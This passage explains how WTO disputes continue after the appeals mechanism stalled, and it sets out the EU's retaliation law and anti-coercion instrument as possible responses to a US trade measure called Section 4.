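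Governments have still brought 55 WTO cases since the appeals stopped. A ruling can strengthen a government's bargaining position even if the other side appeals it. Some governments have also prepared to act without the WTO's permission. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate when an opponent blocks a dispute by appealing to an appeals body that can't hear cases. Since 2023, the EU has also had an "anti-coercion instrument" for cases where a foreign government restricts trade to make the EU or a member state adopt or drop a policy. Section 4 fits that description if its purpose is to change foreign laws. The EU could respond with tariffs or by limiting American companies' access to its services market and public contracts.
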